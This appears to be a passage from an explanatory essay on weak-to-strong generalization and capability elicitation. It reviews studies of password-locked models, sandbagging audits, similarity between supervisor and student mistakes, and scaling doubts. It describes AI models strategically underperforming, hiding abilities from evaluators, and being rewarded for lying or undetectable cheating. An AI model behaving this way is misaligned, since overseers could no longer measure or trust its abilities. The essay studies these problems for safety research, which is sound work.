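Suppose a specialist has identified the 60 programs that the reviewer wrongly passed. To get some idea of whether the model would copy these mistakes, the company could ask it to predict the reviewer's verdicts on those programs before training it on any of her marks. If the model predicts most of the mistakes, it could easily learn to copy them. Failing to predict them would be only slightly reassuring, because the model could still learn the reviewer's habits during training.

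### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Burns and colleagues call the other difference pretraining leakage. Their models learned from text by people, which very likely included simple science questions much like those in SciQ. The weak labels may have mostly elicited knowledge the student had already learned from that text. A superhuman model's best knowledge would not be in any text. The model might acquire it through reinforcement learning, or by finding patterns in its data that nobody had described, and such knowledge might be harder to elicit.

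The experiment in which AlexNet supervised two stronger image models is a partial answer. The stronger models had learned from images with DINO, a method that uses no labels, so they had never seen a correct answer to any classification task. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on each one's internal representation, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. Both classifiers still became more accurate than AlexNet, with PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42.

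Flawed labels can therefore draw out something that a model learned without seeing any answers. This is encouraging, but people had taken the photographs and chosen the categories, and a model that groups photographs by what they show will probably separate many of those categories even without labels. An insight about software that no programmer has had might not match any category that people use. The better student also remained 10.7 points below its ceiling. When Jeon and colleagues had AlexNet label unfamiliar kinds of image for a modern model, plain training recovered almost none of the gap.

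Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because a prompted model in effect produces a likely continuation of human text. If they are right, we should be especially careful about extending the results of internal coherence maximization (ICM) to superhuman models, since its main form judges labels by how well the model can predict them in a prompt.

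### People's mistakes and models' mistakes

People and small models can also find different problems hard. Burns and colleagues note this about their chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings were based on how people did on them. For the language tasks, they had GPT-4 pick the easier question from pairs of questions. They checked the resulting rankings against human difficulty levels, where available, and against small models' confidence. The measures agreed fairly well on reasoning tasks such as competition mathematics, but not on some other language tasks. For instance, GPT-4 tended to rank longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

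Any method that relies on people labelling the cases they find easy may not improve a model on much harder ones. Training models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles also improved their accuracy on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the models did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

How much a student gains seems to depend partly on whether its own mistakes resemble its supervisor's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Before training the students, they measured how far each pair agreed beyond what chance would produce:

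$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{actual agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student is 75% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer on 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. (The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.)

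Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student has more to teach it. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

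The supervisors in this study had trained on ground truth and were initially more accurate than the students, averaging 79.2% against 75.1%. Training on the weak labels raised the students to 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%. The researchers argue that part of this gain was new knowledge from the supervisor rather than elicitation. They cite the trained students' 42.2% accuracy on questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, if the questions had only two possible answers, as in the original experiments, two training runs of the same model could easily differ on the hard ones by chance. The evidence for elicitation is better, since the students were right on 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong.

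This study suggests that the company's reviewer could give quite useful marks if her mistakes differ from the model's. She may know how customers use the software, while the model is better at following a variable through 40 functions. But her mistakes can be easy for the model to predict even if it wouldn't make them itself. If she passes any long program that runs, the model could learn this habit from a few hundred marks. Goel and colleagues measured whether the student and supervisor made similar mistakes, but not whether the student could learn to predict the supervisor's.

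The company might also consider replacing the reviewer with another AI model, but the researchers' findings on this are less encouraging. Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. People's mistakes may not stay distinct from models' either. The researchers cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

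The direct evidence from human labels is limited and mostly unfavourable. On author-gender prediction, the model did not reach the accuracy with annotators' labels that it could reach with correct labels, though the annotators' labels were barely better than chance. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on people's erroneous labels made language models worse than they had been after pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Such an experiment would help separate this doubt from the others, because researchers could use tasks with known answers and change only who supplies the labels.

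### When the model does not show what it can do

Elicitation is harder if a model represents the task correctly but still gives worse answers than it could. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The experiments with weak labels mostly used pretrained models that had no apparent tendency to sandbag.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models with deliberately hidden abilities to find out whether fine-tuning could recover them. For most tasks, they did this in three steps:

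1. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do the task well.
2. They trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate its answers. The small model attempted the task but did it badly.
3. They fine-tuned the large model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the small model's answers when it did not.

Without the password, the model performed about as well as Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to restore its hidden ability through further training that didn't use the password. The tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, and answering exam questions from MMLU.

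| What the further training used | How much of the hidden ability it restored |
|---|---|
| High-quality demonstrations, mostly from GPT-4 or an answer key | Nearly all of it for programs, mathematics and exam questions, but clearly less for explaining faults |
| Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model | More than Llama-7B's own ability, but often far from all of it |
| The small model's own poor answers | A slight improvement on two of the four tasks |
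| Scores for the model's own answers, but no demonstrations | Most of it for programs and explaining faults, less for mathematics |

A single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the model's hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, while the exam questions took a few hundred. Training on demonstrations from one category of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others, often even when each category had its own password.

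The results with Llama-7B are the most relevant to the company, because its reviewer would also be a worse programmer than the model. The trained models outperformed Llama-7B, which Greenblatt and colleagues attribute to weak-to-strong generalization, but extra demonstrations did not close the remaining gap. They think this limitation weakens some real safety evaluations, such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to measure its dangerous abilities.

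When they had no demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of the best solutions, and they repeated this 50 times. This can work only if the model sometimes produces a good solution. If 2% of its attempts are correct, a round will contain about 13 correct solutions, but if only one in 10,000 is correct, most rounds will contain none. Pythia-1B was very bad at mathematics, so a model imitating it rarely found a correct solution, and training recovered less. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

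The scores in these experiments depended on whether the answer was correct, but the company's reviewer could reward an improvement only if she could see it. Once she passed every program the model wrote, her marks would no longer train it to improve, even if it could write much better programs.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that came to underperform in some other way. They follow a simple rule, and the researchers had trained them to do the task well when the password was present, so the hidden ability was probably very salient. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that had learned it through later fine-tuning. The number needed was still small.

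Later work still relies heavily on training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) recommends training a model on the kind of task it will face in the evaluation, but says more research is needed on how well this will work in the long term. It also includes prompts meant to bring out a model's best effort. One offers 1,000 points for a correct and complete answer and takes away 10,000 for obvious sandbagging. Prompts are easy to try, but a low score after a hundred of them would not show that the model lacks the ability, since the next one might reveal it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead tries to change how attention heads, a type of component inside the model, work together.

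Judging by the Llama-7B demonstrations, weak labels would recover part of a withheld ability but might leave much of it hidden. The company would not know how much, because it would have no password to unlock the model's full ability and measure it.

### Expectations about scaling

Some researchers who expect these methods to scale assume that the gap between people and the model will be limited. Burns and colleagues adopt a plan by their co-authors Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in which people need to supervise only the first model that can do alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) by itself. That model then works out how to supervise more capable ones. The first such model might be only moderately superhuman, so weak-to-strong methods might have to bridge a gap of at most, say, four orders of magnitude in effective computing power. The experiments covered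 models up to seven orders of magnitude apart, though it is unclear where a human reviewer belongs on that scale.

The researchers list what else the plan assumes, and say that they do not think these assumptions necessarily hold:

- Pretrained models will not be deceptive before anyone fine-tunes them, which would rule out much of the deliberate underperformance described above.
- Some concept that is good enough for the purpose, such as honesty, will be natural to the model. The probes that followed Alice's opinion show that a concept can be present and still lose out to a more salient one.
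- The elicited concept will be robust enough to serve as a reward, or will not need to withstand much training against it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, long training tended to find the weaknesses of imperfect rewards.
- The period with moderately superhuman models will last long enough for people to use them to solve the rest of the problem.

Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the study that introduced ICM, sounds more confident. In an online comment, Wen accused another commenter of confusing elicitation with scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work they cannot judge alone. Wen thinks unsupervised and weakly supervised elicitation methods definitely have the potential to scale to superhuman models. The evidence from large models is mixed. ICM worked reasonably well on Claude Sonnet 4, but the method that the automated researchers found made no clear difference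 on the same model.

Others are more doubtful that success on tasks with known answers is good evidence about tasks without them. Canavan and colleagues think the usual test datasets could make elicitation look more effective than it is, because they lack difficulties that real tasks would have. Greenblatt and colleagues found fine-tuning effective on the whole, but warn that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people giving the demonstrations.

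Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI alignment, adds that people may be unable to judge a model's behaviour even when it is safe to test it. They might then reward it for lying, or for cheating in ways they can't detect. He considers two questions open: which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour, and whether scalable oversight is viable. Even good judgement would not be enough, since developers can already tell when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) has worked, but they still can't reliably prevent it.

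Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about eliciting useful work than about making a model safe, because once a model is safe, developers can often fail at elicitation and try again. Being able to retry helps only if they eventually find out that they failed. They would probably hear about a program that crashes, but might never learn that the model could have written a much better one.

Some tasks that are too hard for people get an answer later. Wen gives the example of predicting research results. Researchers could have people guess how a few thousand unfinished experiments will turn out, train a model on the guesses, and score it once the results come in. The labels would contain real human mistakes, and the answers could not have been in the pretraining text. A high PGR on this task would be much better evidence that the results carry over than a high PGR on SciQ. The model might still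 behave differently on questions that no later result will settle, such as whether a program's design was the best available.
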